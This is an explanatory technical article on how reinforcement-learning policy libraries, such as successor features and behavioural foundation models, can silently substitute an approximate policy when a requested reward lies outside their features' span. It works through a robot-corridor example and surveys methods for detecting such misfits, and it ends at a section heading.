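# Detecting when a composed policy only approximates what the user asked for

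## What happens when a policy library is asked for something it cannot express?

A policy library is a set of trained behaviours that an agent, such as a robot or a simulated character, can use to produce new behaviour without further training. The agent learns these behaviours through reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning based on numerical rewards. Learning each task from scratch this way is slow, so researchers look for ways to reuse what an agent has already learned. When a request arrives, a short calculation selects or combines stored behaviours to produce a composite policy, which the agent can start using at once.

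The usual calculations return a composite policy for every request. If no combination of the library's policies matches the request, they return the closest one by some mathematical measure, and the output does not mark it as a substitute. Silent approximation occurs when the agent carries out the substitute and nobody tells the user.

For example, a robot might carry things from one end of a building to the other through either a short, noisy tiled corridor or a longer, quiet carpeted one. The user wants no noise at night. A trip over the tiles has a penalty of 0 by day and 1 at night, and a trip over the carpet has a penalty of c at any hour, for the nuisance of the delay. The robot can read a clock.

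### Rewards, policies and values

A reward is the number an agent receives after each step. A cost is a negative reward, so a night trip over the tiles has a reward of −1. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, where the state is whatever the agent can observe that bears on its choice (here, its position and the time). "Always take the tiles" and "tiles by day, carpet at night" are both policies. The agent's objective is the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

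The action-value Q(s, a) of a policy is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An agent that has these values can improve on the policy by taking the action with the highest value in each state. But the values depend on the reward, so when the user wants something else, every stored value is out of date, even though the building and the robot's motors haven't changed.

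*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, describes one remedy as a form of caching. The agent stores the answers to certain questions about the future and can look them up with little computation. This makes it less flexible, since it can accurately answer only those questions.

### Successor features and generalized policy improvement

The best-known scheme of this sort comes from *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016). It describes each step by a fixed list of numbers, called features, which a function φ computes. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) suggests thinking of the features as salient events that may be good or bad for the agent. A task is then a list of weights w, one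 per feature, called the task vector, and the reward for a step is the weighted sum φ·w.

Suppose the robot's features record only which corridor it took, (1, 0) for tiles and (0, 1) for carpet. A task vector of (−2, −1) then represents a user who minds the tiles twice as much as the carpet. The span of the features is the set of all rewards that can be built by weighting them in this way. A user who wants a small penalty for the tiles by day and a large one at night has made an out-of-span request, because no pair of weights produces that reward. A weighted sum can represent any reward if the features are chosen to suit it since, as Barreto and colleagues note, the desired reward could itself be one of the features. The limit applies once somebody has fixed the features and a new request comes in.

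The successor features of a policy, written ψ(s, a), are the discounted sum of the features to expect after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The weights are the same at every step, so they factor out of the sum:

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w

Suppose a policy takes the agent over the tiles now and again one step later. With γ = 0.9, the entry for tiles in ψ is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and for a user who gives the tiles a weight of −0.5, the value is −0.95. For another user, only the weight changes, so the agent needs no new experience to evaluate the policy on the new task.

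Generalized policy improvement (GPI) then combines the library's policies by taking, in each state, the action with the highest value under any of them. Barreto and colleagues proved that the resulting policy does at least as well as every policy in the library, in every state, if the values are exact. If the values are off by up to ε, the guarantee loosens by 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε when γ = 0.9.

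The composite policy can also outperform every policy in the library. Suppose the robot has two policies, always tiles and always carpet, and each trip is a separate decision, so discounting plays no part. Suppose also, for now, that it has the correct value of each policy at each hour. By day, tiles are worth 0 and carpet is worth −c, so tiles are better. At night, tiles are worth −1 and carpet is still worth −c, so carpet is better for any c below 1. GPI would therefore choose tiles by day and carpet at night, which neither stored policy does.

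This guarantee is only a lower bound relative to the policies in the library. Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) stress in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* that GPI policies need not be optimal. If every policy in the library is poor, the GPI policy is guaranteed only to be no worse than the best of them. The guarantee also applies only to φ·w, the reward that the task vector represents, which may not be the reward the user had in mind.

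### How a reward becomes a task vector

Someone or something has to supply the weights. In a behavioural foundation model, supplying them as a task vector (usually written z) is the only way to choose a policy. The model is a network pretrained without rewards on experience of an environment, and it has a policy for every task vector. According to *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026), researchers have used these models to imitate demonstrations quickly and to control humanoid robots.

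*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that policy libraries can provide near-optimal policies for any given reward function. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues, 2026) more accurately claims near-optimality only for rewards in the span of the features.

Retrieval works as follows. The user supplies a reward, either as a formula or as a sample of states with a reward attached to each. Linear regression then finds the z that makes the average squared difference between φ(s)·z and the reward r(s) as small as possible. The solution has a closed form,

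z = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φr]

where E stands for the average over the states in a dataset, and the agent runs the policy stored for that z. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, set out the theorem behind the procedure: if the reward lies in the span, the regression recovers its weights and the policy is optimal, assuming that training succeeded. In their tests on 13 simulated tasks, the best model reached on average 81% of the score of a conventional algorithm that had trained on each task separately with the same data. So the method often works well, which is part of why its failures are easy to miss.

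In the corridor example, suppose day and night are equally common in the data. The regression has to fit a single tile weight to a reward of 0 by day and −1 at night, so it chooses the midpoint, −0.5. The carpet's weight is −c, which fits exactly. The projection residual, the part of the reward that the fit drops, is +0.5 on every tile trip by day and −0.5 at night. Because the task vector (−0.5, −c) doesn't depend on the time, the robot takes whichever corridor has the smaller penalty under these weights, day and night, even though it can read the time.

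| Cost of the carpet, c | Best behaviour for the user | What the robot does | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Tiles by day, carpet at night | Carpet always | 0.3 on every day trip |
| 0.7 | Tiles by day, carpet at night | Tiles always | 0.3 on every night trip |
| 1.2 | Tiles always | Tiles always | None |

With c at 0.7, the robot makes noise every night, which is the one thing the user asked it not to do. With c at 0.3, the nights are quiet, but the robot takes pointless detours by day that the user may never notice. During the day, the stored policy "always tiles" serves the user better than the composite does. The GPI guarantee doesn't prevent this, because the carpet is the better choice under the fitted reward.

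As long as the features are not redundant, the regression formula has exactly one solution for every reward, however poorly the features fit it. Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, point out the extreme case, a reward so unrelated to the features that its projection onto them is zero. This happens in the corridor example if the user rewards the switching itself, with +1 for tiles by day or carpet at night and −1 for the reverse. The reward in each corridor then averages to zero, so the task vector is (0, 0) and every action has the same value.

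Real samples are rarely balanced enough to produce a zero vector, which could have served as an alarm. If the sample for each corridor holds 51 day trips and 49 night trips, the fit is (0.02, −0.02). Sikchi and colleagues rescale their task vectors to unit length, and so do Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*. Rescaling doesn't change which policy is best, because it only multiplies the reward by a positive constant. But it turns (0.02, −0.02) into (0.71, −0.71), the same vector that a user with a clear preference for tiles over carpet would produce.

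Forward-backward representations learn the features and the long-run predictions together, but with a task vector of d numbers, their policies are exactly optimal only for a d-dimensional family of rewards, as with any other choice of features. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that these models can in theory represent any reward function, but Touati and colleagues explain that in a continuous environment, an exact model needs a task vector of infinite length.

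### Four places where intent can be lost

The fit is only one of four conversions between the user's wish and the robot's trip down a corridor. The wish is converted to a stated reward, the reward to a task vector, the task vector to a policy, and the policy to an outcome.

The user asked for "no noise at night", and the stated reward gives that noise a penalty of 1. If the carpet has a penalty of 1.2, tiles score higher at night, so the reward is wrong for a user who meant an outright ban, even before the library is used. The standard methods have no safeguard against this error. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) states that the framework's main assumption is that the reward function is fully known at test time.

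Some requests are also hard to express as a reward for each step. For example, a user may want the robot's route to be unpredictable so that a thief cannot lie in wait. Rewarding each corridor can make one better than the others or make them all equally good, but it cannot require the robot to choose at random. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) shows that forward-backward models may retrieve only deterministic policies, so they may not be able to retrieve a solution for objectives like this.

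The clock dropped out when the stated reward was converted to a task vector. The features limit how closely the vector can match the reward, but the sample matters too. Least squares minimises average squared error, so common states dominate the result. Tu and colleagues describe tasks in which the states with the highest reward are rare, and the fit can be worst in those states. If nine in ten of the robot's recorded trips were by day, the tile weight would be −0.1, and the robot would rattle over the tiles every night for any c above 0.1.

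A faithful task vector can still lead to a poor policy. A behavioural foundation model has to learn good policies for a continuum of task vectors at once, and Sikchi and colleagues tested whether this hurts performance on individual tasks. They took the reconstructed reward φ·z, which lies in the span by construction, and searched each model's stored policies for better ones under that reward, using the kind of data the model had trained on. Performance rose by about 10 to 15% for two of the three models. They tentatively attribute this to imperfect pretraining, because a perfectly trained model would already have returned the best policy.

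Lastly, a policy that is right for the task vector can have the wrong effect in the building. The framework of Barreto and colleagues assumes that only the reward varies and the environment's dynamics stay fixed. If workers take up the carpet for cleaning, the robot will still head for the "carpeted" corridor at night and make its noise on bare concrete, even though every earlier step was correct. Gaps in the training data can cause similar failures. Touati and colleagues warn that their methods will not cover tasks too different from the actions on record. They also tested only in deterministic environments, and a building full of people is not deterministic.

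The user sees only the final behavior. Noise at night might come from a penalty set too low, a missing feature, a badly trained policy or a missing carpet, and each needs a different fix.

### A reward outside the span is not the same as a missing behaviour

It is tempting to read "outside the span" as "beyond what the library can do". Either can occur without the other.

With the carpet at 1.2, the user's reward is still just as far outside the span, but the robot does exactly what the user would want. Touati and colleagues give a cleaner example, in which an agent steps left or right around a ring of positions and the features are the sine and cosine of its angle. A reward of 1 at some goal position and 0 elsewhere is not a weighted sum of those two features, but they are enough to produce optimal policies for every goal on the ring. The regression replaces the spike at the goal with a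 smooth wave that peaks there, so climbing the wave leads the agent to the goal.

Plain map coordinates do much worse as features, although they look like a more natural choice. A weighted sum of x and y can favour going further in some direction, but it cannot single out a spot in the middle of a maze, and in experiments, successor features built on such coordinates did not solve the maze tasks. The amount of distortion matters less than whether the distorted reward still favours the right actions. Tu and colleagues state more generally that the retrieved policy loses nothing if the fitted reward equals the intended one. It also loses nothing, however wrong the fitted reward is, if it visits each state as often as the best policy would.

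The regression can also retrieve the wrong behaviour even when the library contains the right one. Sikchi and colleagues tested this by freezing all the policies in several behavioural foundation models and searching only over the task vector, using the true reward as feedback. After 20 episodes, performance had risen by about 10% on standard simulated control tasks and by about 40% on a simulated humanoid.

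Tu and colleagues achieved something similar without any practice. They adjusted the fitted vector so that high-reward states stayed clearly above low-reward ones. On one maze task they also varied the length of the task vector. Lengthening it is the obvious way to widen the span, and *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that a longer vector broadens the set of tasks a model trains on. Least squares succeeded in 74% of attempts with 50 features but only 9% with 500. The adjusted vector succeeded in about 80% with the same 500 features and the same policies, so the library already contained policies that worked and least squares had failed to select them. The number of reward samples stayed fixed, so part of the drop probably came from fitting too many weights to too little data.

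Alegre and colleagues build on a method known as the option keyboard, which lets the weights change from state to state. In the corridor example, weights of (0, −c) by day and (−1, −c) at night, with c below 1, would make the robot switch corridors as the user wished, using the two stored policies and the features it already has. No single task vector can express that preference. But the agent must first learn the rule for changing the weights, which takes more training.

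In the opposite case, the features express the reward exactly, but the library has no optimal policy for it. A library is guaranteed to contain an optimal policy for every reward in the span only if it contains what Alegre and colleagues call a convex coverage set. The number of policies in such a set often grows exponentially with the number of features, so practical libraries contain fewer.

Suppose the robot has two extra features, one for tiles at night and one for pressing a button, so that the user's reward now lies exactly in the span of the features. A gate blocks the carpeted corridor until the robot presses a button in the hall, and the library holds a single policy, which always takes the tiles. It is night, γ is 0.9, and the rewards are −1 for the tiles, −0.3 for the carpet and −0.2 for pressing the button. GPI compares taking the tiles at once, worth −1, with pressing the button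 and then following the stored policy over the tiles, worth −0.2 − 0.9 = −1.1, so it picks the tiles. Pressing the button and then taking the carpet would have been worth −0.2 − 0.27 = −0.47, but GPI evaluates only a single action followed by a stored policy, and no stored policy takes the carpet. A check on how well the features fit the request would not detect the problem, because the fit is exact.

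## How much does a poor fit between the requested reward and the library's features reveal?

The gate example shows that a policy can fail even when the fit is perfect. More often the fit is imperfect, and the regression that produces the task vector also shows by how much. Subtracting the fitted reward from the requested one takes no new data and almost no computation, so the difference is the easiest warning sign to compute for a policy library. But the difference can be small only because of which states were recorded, and its size doesn't determine how much the user loses.

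### Measuring the residual

Write w for the task vector that least squares returns. The projection residual is then

e = r − φ·w

which is one number for each sampled state. To turn these numbers into a warning, somebody has to summarise them, and the choice of summary matters.

Suppose the robot's recorded trips are split evenly between the two corridors, and half the trips in each are at night, so the residual is again ±0.5 on the tiles and 0 on the carpet. The root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average squared residual, is √0.125, or about 0.35, and the largest absolute residual is 0.5. The RMS reflects the error in a typical state, so it can be small even when the error in a rare state is large. The maximum reveals that error, but a single mislabelled state can also make it large.

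Both are in the units of the reward, so neither can be compared between a user who scores noise out of 1 and one who scores it out of 100. Dividing the mean squared residual by the variance of the requested reward gives the share of variance unexplained, which doesn't depend on the user's scale. With the carpet penalty at 0.7, the share is 93%, which rightly suggests a poor fit. The share falls to 51% at 1.2 and 7% at 3, even though the fit is equally wrong about the night in all three cases. This happens because a larger carpet penalty adds variance that the features can explain, so the unexplained part becomes a smaller share of the total.

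Behavioural foundation models rescale the task vector to unit length, which also rescales the fitted reward and can make an exact fit look inexact. With the carpet at 0.7, the fitted vector (−0.5, −0.7) becomes (−0.58, −0.81), and the carpet, which had fitted exactly, now has a residual of 0.11. The residual therefore has to be computed from the weights before rescaling.

The residual also has to be measured on states that the regression did not use. Least squares minimizes the residual on its own sample, so with enough weights it will fit the noise too. Suppose the features can express the reward exactly, the labels have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, and there are 500 features and 1,000 labelled states. If the features are well spread out, the RMS residual will be about 0.07 on those states and about 0.14 on new ones. With only 500 labelled states, the regression can match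 every label, so the residual is zero whatever the user asked for.

### Setting a threshold

The residual is never exactly zero on real labels, so the system needs a threshold, and the level of noise in the labels is a natural starting point. If a person or a vision model labels the same states twice, the typical difference between the two labels, divided by √2, estimates the standard deviation of that noise. A request that the features can express perfectly would leave a held-out residual near that level.

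The designer can set a more exact threshold by using tasks known to be in the span of the features. The designer draws a random weight vector, computes the reward φ·w on the recorded states, adds noise at the measured level and runs the usual fit. Repeating this a thousand times shows how large the held-out residual gets when the features can express the reward. A threshold at the 99th percentile would flag about one in a hundred expressible requests by mistake. This procedure accounts for the sample size and any quirks of the fitting code, which a threshold based on noise alone would not.

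A threshold set this way separates real misfit from chance, but it can't show whether the misfit is harmful, because none of the calibration tasks has any misfit. To learn that, the designer would need to run the policies on a second set of tasks, known to be outside the span of the library's features, and measure the loss.

Misfits that occur only in rare conditions are hard to catch with any threshold on the RMS residual. If one trip in a hundred is at night, the misfit contributes an RMS of only 0.07. Noise of 0.1 brings the total to 0.12, barely above the noise alone, although the fit is wrong by 0.99 on every night trip over the tiles. Averaging the residual within groups of similar states detects such misfits much more reliably. Out of 10,000 trips, about 50 would be over the tiles at night, and their average residual would be −0.99 with a standard error of about 0.014.

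Somebody has to think of grouping the trips by hour. A less demanding option is to train a small model to predict the residual from everything the robot can sense. Pure noise is unpredictable, so if the model predicts residuals on new states better than chance, the sensors record something that the features leave out. This wouldn't help a robot without a clock, because the same trip over the tiles would score 0 on some occasions and −1 on others, and the robot couldn't distinguish that from noise.

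### What the recorded data leave out

The regression uses only the states in its sample, and neither the features nor the user's wishes determine which states those are. Here is the corridor example again, with half the trips on each surface but different numbers of night trips in the data.

| Share of recorded trips at night | Fitted tile weight | RMS residual on recorded trips | RMS residual if half of future trips are at night | Error on a night trip over the tiles |
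|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | −0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| A tenth | −0.1 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.0 |

As the data includes fewer night trips, the residual shrinks even though the fitted reward matches what the user wants less well. With no night trips, the regression assigns no penalty to tiles, so the robot rattles over them every night while every summary of the residual is zero.

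Holding out states at random doesn't help here, because the held-out trips are also by day. The user needs the figure in the fourth column, which requires rewards from the conditions in which the robot will work. If a few night trips exist, the designer can give them more weight in the regression; otherwise, somebody has to label some.

A standard statistical check for unfamiliar inputs also fails. It flags a new state if its features are unusual compared with those in the sample, but the robot's features for a tile trip are (1, 0) at any hour, so a night trip looks ordinary. The check has to compare the raw sensor readings, including the clock, because a check based on the features misses whatever they omit.

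Sikchi and colleagues give two reasons why the standard fit goes wrong in behavioural foundation models: the rewarding states are poorly covered, and the models learn their features without information about which rewards will be requested.

### Can a confidence set show that no task vector fits?

An agent can also collect the missing labels itself. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella et al., 2025) describes OpTI-BFM, a method that starts with no labelled data. The agent tries a policy, observes the reward at each step, updates its estimate of the task vector and uses that estimate to pick the next policy. In tests on 12 simulated locomotion tasks, after five episodes, or about 5,000 steps, OpTI-BFM matched the usual regression on 50,000 labelled states.

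The method tracks its uncertainty with a confidence set, a region of task vectors that should contain the true one with high probability. It runs the policy that would do best under the most favourable vector in the region, so the agent tries behaviours that might be good. If no task vector fits the user's reward, one might expect the region to become empty eventually and reveal the poor fit.

That can't happen, because of how the method builds the region. Its centre ẑ is the least-squares estimate, with a small penalty λ on large weights, and it contains every z for which

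(z − ẑ)ᵀ V (z − ẑ) ≤ β², with V = λI + Σ φφᵀ

The centre always satisfies this condition, so the region always contains at least one vector. The matrix V depends only on the features of the states visited. The radius β depends on V, the assumed noise, an assumed limit on the length of the true task vector and the chosen confidence level. The observed rewards therefore affect only the region's centre, not its size or shape, however badly they fit the features.

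In the corridor example, suppose the carpet carries a penalty of 0.7 and the robot has made 100 trips in each corridor, half of them at night. With λ = 1, an assumed noise level of 0.1 and a length limit of 1.5, the 95% region gives a tile weight of −0.50 ± 0.19. After 1,000 trips in each corridor, the range narrows to −0.50 ± 0.06. Yet every tile trip scored either 0 or −1, and the region would be identical if they had all scored exactly −0.5. The narrow range is therefore no evidence that any vector fits.

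Rupf and colleagues state that their main guarantee requires the reward to be in the span of the features, apart from zero-mean random noise. The total regret over n episodes then grows roughly as √n, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. In an appendix, they relax the assumption and allow a misfit of up to ζ in any state. This adds a term proportional to n to the regret bound, so the guarantee no longer rules out a constant loss in every episode.

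They also show how much larger the radius must be to allow for the misfit. In the corridor, with ζ = 0.5, the range for the tile weight becomes about ±3.2 after 200 trips and ±3.8 after 2,000. This range is too wide to help choose a corridor, and it doesn't narrow with more trips. Someone also has to supply ζ, the quantity a misfit detector is supposed to find.

Two small changes, neither part of OpTI-BFM, would make the method more informative. The simpler one is to check the residuals, which the agent can compute from data it already has. Residuals of 0.5 are implausible if the noise is 0.1. The other is to build separate confidence sets for different conditions and check whether they overlap. With 50 trips per corridor by day and 50 at night, the range for the tile weight is 0 ± 0.26 by day and −0.98 ± 0.26 at night. These ranges don't overlap, so no single task vector fits both conditions.

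A variant that Rupf and colleagues tested for a different purpose could produce a similar signal. When they changed a simulated walker's target speed partway through a long run, the standard method struggled to follow the change, but a variant that gave old observations less weight kept up. In the corridor, if the features don't include the time of day, this variant's estimate of the task vector would shift every evening as if the user had changed the request. A task vector that alternates on a schedule suggests that the features are missing whatever sets the schedule.

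### Features that grow alike

The span can also shrink before any user makes a request. Jajoo and colleagues studied features that a network learns by predicting its own next feature vector from the current one and the action. This is simpler than the usual training methods, but the network can make perfect predictions by giving every state the same features. Standard precautions prevented a complete collapse. Even so, the features of different states became more similar on average during training, which reduced the range of rewards they could express.

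Their remedy is to penalize the difference between the average of φφᵀ and the identity matrix, which pushes the features to vary independently of each other. Even a small penalty improved returns by a statistically significant margin over four training runs. The method also outperformed the other ways of learning features on five of six datasets with narrow coverage of the environment.

Features that are nearly alike can produce a misleadingly good residual. Suppose training has drifted so that the tiles have features (1, 0.99) and the carpet (0.99, 1). Because the two vectors still differ, the regression can fit any pair of average rewards for the corridors, and the residual is the same as before. But to give the tiles −0.5 and the carpet −0.7, it now needs weights of about 9.7 and −10.3. An error of 0.01 in the average tile reward would change each weight by about 0.5. The fitted reward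 is still accurate on the recorded states, but it could be very wrong in a state whose features are slightly different. If the features become identical, the regression can only give both corridors the same reward, so the preference between them is lost.

Designers can check for this before any request arrives by computing the eigenvalues of the average of φφᵀ. An eigenvalue near zero means that some combination of the features hardly varies across the data, so any reward that depends on that combination will need large and unstable weights. Even when no eigenvalue is near zero, the features may still fit a particular user's request poorly. The penalty makes the features different from each other, but it doesn't ensure that they capture everything a user might care about, such as the time of day.

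### The same residual can cost a lot or nothing

Even when the data are good, the features are varied and the residual is accurate, the residual doesn't determine how much the user loses. When half of the trips are at night, the RMS residual is 0.35 whatever the carpet penalty is, because the features always fit that penalty exactly. Yet the user lost something in two of the three earlier cases and nothing in the third.

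We also need to know the margin by which one corridor beats the other under the fitted reward, because the residual changes the user's decision only if it is larger than that margin.

| Cost of the carpet, c | Choice under the fitted reward | Margin | Residual against that choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Carpet | 0.2 | 0.5 by day | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | Tiles | 0.2 | 0.5 at night | 0.3 |
| 1.2 | Tiles | 0.7 | 0.5 at night | None |

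In the first two rows, the loss is the residual minus the margin. In the last row, the margin is larger than the residual, so the robot makes the right choice despite the misfit. A system that reports the residual should therefore report the margin next to it.

Even a huge residual can be harmless over many steps. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that what they called potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, however large the potentials are. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′. Over a whole run, the discounted additions cancel in pairs, because the potential added on arriving in a state is subtracted on leaving it. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and that is the same for every policy.

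For example, suppose a trip takes two steps, one into a corridor and one out of it, and the user's reward lies in the span of the features. Somebody adds a potential of 10 inside either corridor and 0 everywhere else, perhaps to encourage the robot to set off. With γ = 0.9, the robot gains 9 on entering and loses 10 on leaving, which is a loss of 9 after discounting, so the two cancel. The robot's features are the same for both steps, so the regression averages +9 and −10, lowers the weight of each corridor by 0.5 and leaves a residual of ±9.5. That is 27 times the RMS residual in the original example, but the user loses nothing because the comparison between the corridors hasn't changed.

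The reward change is harmless here, but the regression can still mishandle it. If the log is missing half of the exits from the tiled corridor, the average addition on the tiles is about +2.7 instead of −0.5, and the robot will use the tiles at any hour. The designer can avoid this by removing the shaping before the fit. If the shaping is unknown, the designer can fit a potential along with the weights and measure only the error that remains.

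A constant added to every reward is a special case of shaping in which every state has the same potential. If a task runs indefinitely, a residual that is the same everywhere can be ignored.

### Estimating the value that the fit dropped

The comparison with the margin works in the corridor because each trip is a single decision. In longer tasks, small residuals can add up over many steps, or a large one can occur in a state that the robot never visits. The important quantity is therefore the residual's total effect along the path that a policy will take.

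Values are sums of rewards, so they split in the same way that the reward does. Sikchi and colleagues give the result for any stored policy:

Q_r(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w + Q_e(s, a)

A policy's value under the requested reward is the sum of two terms. The first is the value that the library computes from its successor features. The second, Q_e, is the value the same policy would have if the residual e were the reward, and the library leaves it out. If the residual is pure shaping, Q_e is the same for every action in a given state, so it can't affect the choice between them.

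At night, with the carpet at 0.7, the library's values are −0.5 for the tiles and −0.7 for the carpet. Q_e is −0.5 for the tiles and 0 for the carpet, so the corrected values are −1 and −0.7, and the robot chooses the carpet. By day, Q_e for the tiles is +0.5, which raises their corrected value to 0, and the robot chooses the tiles. Adding Q_e therefore makes the robot switch corridors as the user wished, using the two policies it already has.

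Nobody knows Q_e in advance, but an agent can learn it. Sikchi and colleagues train a small network, called a residual critic, to supply the difference between the library's value and the true one. After each step, the agent compares its current estimate with the reward it received plus the estimated value of the next state, then adjusts the critic to reduce the gap while keeping the library's estimate fixed. Since the critic only has to learn a correction, it can be much smaller than a full value network. Theirs had two layers of 64 units, while the networks they trained from scratch had layers of 1,024 units. Removing the residual critic clearly hurt performance on the simpler simulated bodies but made little difference on the humanoid.

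The critic was built to guide a search for better policies, but its output could also serve as a warning. The misfit matters if the critic's correction changes which action is best in states the robot often visits, but not if the ranking of actions stays the same, even when the correction is large. This is the margin test from the corridor, applied to whole futures instead of single trips.

The warning could fail in several ways. The critic needs the clock as an input, or it will average day and night just as the regression did. It also needs rewards from night trips. Without them, e is zero everywhere in the data and the critic learns that no correction is needed. In the method as Sikchi and colleagues run it, the policy changes during training while the library's estimate stays fixed, so the critic corrects for the policy change as well as the misfit. It also corrects for any errors in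 the successor features. To measure the misfit alone, a system would have to hold the policy fixed and train the critic on e itself. The correction also covers only policies already in the library, so it would not reveal a better policy outside it.

### The nearest reward need not select the nearest behaviour

Least squares assumes that the policy for the closest reward is a good substitute for the policy the user wants. Sikchi and colleagues tested this assumption by searching over task vectors, which raised performance by about 10 to 40% without changing any stored policy. The searches covered 64 simulated tasks, 45 of them with a humanoid, and four families of behavioural foundation model. One search method, ReLA, uses the residual critic. The other, LoLA, runs the policies for slightly altered task vectors from the same starting state and moves towards the vectors that score best.

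Some of the gain could come from making up for badly trained policies, and searching under the reconstructed reward φ·w helps to isolate that part. The same algorithm gave consistently better results under the user's true reward. Since only the reward differed between the two searches, the gap is a fairly direct measure of how much performance is lost by projecting the true reward onto the library's features.

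Searching under the reconstructed reward while the agent gathered new experience could even lower performance. The researchers suspect that the reconstructed reward becomes less accurate in states outside the training data and the search then leads the agent further astray. If so, a residual measured on the recorded states understates the error in the states the agent visits.

The angle between two task vectors is also a poor guide to how far a substitute behaviour is from the right one. ReLA moved much further from the least-squares vector than LoLA did, but the two ended with similar performance on the simpler bodies.

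Tu and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to explain these results. Let Δr be the fitted reward minus the requested one, and let ΔM be the difference in how often the retrieved policy and the best policy visit each state, with later visits discounted. If the retrieved policy is optimal for the fitted reward, then

loss ≤ ‖ΔM‖₁ · ‖Δr‖∞

The first factor adds up the differences in visits over all states, using the starting state that gives the largest total. The second is the largest error in the reward. Because the factors are multiplied, the loss is zero if either factor is zero, which explains the two harmless cases mentioned earlier.

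The theorem follows from writing the loss as the amount by which the fitted reward overrates the retrieved policy relative to the best one, minus the retrieved policy's lead over the best one under the fitted reward. That lead can't be negative, because the retrieved policy is optimal for the fitted reward, so dropping it gives an upper bound. Replacing the error in each state with the largest error in any state then gives the theorem's bound. At night, with the carpet at 0.7, the fitted reward overrates the tiles by 0.5 and puts them ahead by 0.2, so the loss is 0.3, as in the table. The theorem's bound is 1, because the two policies differ by one visit to the tiles and one to the carpet, and the largest error is 0.5.

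The theorem is hard to use as a warning because calculating ΔM requires the best policy, and a system that had the best policy would simply use it. A system can compute a worst-case bound by replacing ‖ΔM‖₁ with its largest possible value, 2/(1 − γ), but this bound is much looser.

Tu and colleagues instead look for a substitute that depends only on the rewards. They argue that a good policy spends more time in high-reward states than in low-reward ones, and that two rewards that rank states in the same order tend to produce similar behaviour. They call this an empirical observation and do not claim to prove it.

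In the corridor, the harmful cases are the ones where the fitted reward changes the user's ranking of states. With the carpet at 0.7, the user ranks tiles at night below carpet, but the fitted reward ranks them above it. At 0.3, the fitted reward reverses the user's order of carpet and tiles by day. At 1.2, it keeps the user's ranking, and nothing is lost. Counting the pairs of sampled states that the fit puts in the wrong order is therefore a useful addition to the RMS, and it needs no extra data.

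But the order of the rewards doesn't always determine the best behaviour. Suppose a robot can collect either a reward of 1 now or a larger reward ten steps away, after which the task ends. With γ = 0.9, a distant reward of 2 is worth only 0.70 now, so the robot should take the 1. If the distant reward is 100, the robot should go and get it, even though the states are ranked the same in both cases.

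Ranking is nevertheless the basis of BLS ("beyond least squares"), their method of adjusting the task vector described earlier. One term of its objective separates high-reward from low-reward states, and the other keeps the fitted reward from moving too far from the original. The adjustment takes a second or two. The table shows its average results on three sets of simulated tasks.

| Benchmark | Measure | Least squares | BLS |
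|---|---|---|---|
| OGBench, navigation and object handling, from state readings | Success rate | 28.7% | 35.1% |
| OGBench, from camera images | Success rate | 30.9% | 34.4% |
| DeepMind Control, simpler bodies | Average return | 563 | 619 |
| HumEnv, humanoid movement | Score relative to an expert | 0.50 | 0.65 |

BLS improved 18 of the 20 DeepMind Control tasks and 42 of the 45 humanoid tasks. On OGBench, the gain from state readings ranged from 2.5 percentage points for one family of features to almost 13 for another, and some tasks got worse. The best balance between the two parts of the objective depends on the task. Moving further from least squares helps when only a few states have any reward, while staying close works better when rewards are spread over many states.

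Tu and colleagues also ran ReLA and LoLA on OGBench, allowing 20 practice episodes per task. ReLA averaged 20.8% and LoLA 27.7%, both below plain least squares. OGBench rewards the agent only for reaching the goal, so if it never gets there in 20 episodes, it has nothing to learn from. Sikchi and colleagues did report gains, but they mostly used tasks with frequent rewards, and some of their runs were far longer. Failing to find a better policy is therefore only weak evidence that the library doesn't contain one, especially when rewards are rare.

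The largest gap appeared when Tu and colleagues asked the humanoid to reach 50 target poses. With a reward for being close to the pose, the policies least squares retrieved succeeded 14% of the time. Forward-backward models can also compute a task vector directly from a target state, without regression. With the same library, that method succeeded 50% of the time, and BLS raised the figure to 52%. So for many of these poses, the library contained a much better policy than the one least squares retrieved. The remaining failures are harder to interpret, because the size of the residual doesn't show whether the library has no policy that reaches those poses or has one that none of these methods retrieves.

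## Can performance guarantees warn that a much better policy exists?

A poor fit does little harm if the policy the library returns is nearly as good as any policy could be. Checking this directly would require training on the request, which the library is meant to avoid. But some theorems give an upper bound on the best policy's value without finding that policy. Training can add little if the bound is close to the value of a policy the library already has, but if the bound is far higher, a much better policy may exist, and the system could issue a warning.

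Some of these theorems use only the differences between rewards. Others also use the values that stored policies reach on their own tasks, which can make their bounds much tighter.

### A limit based on differences between rewards

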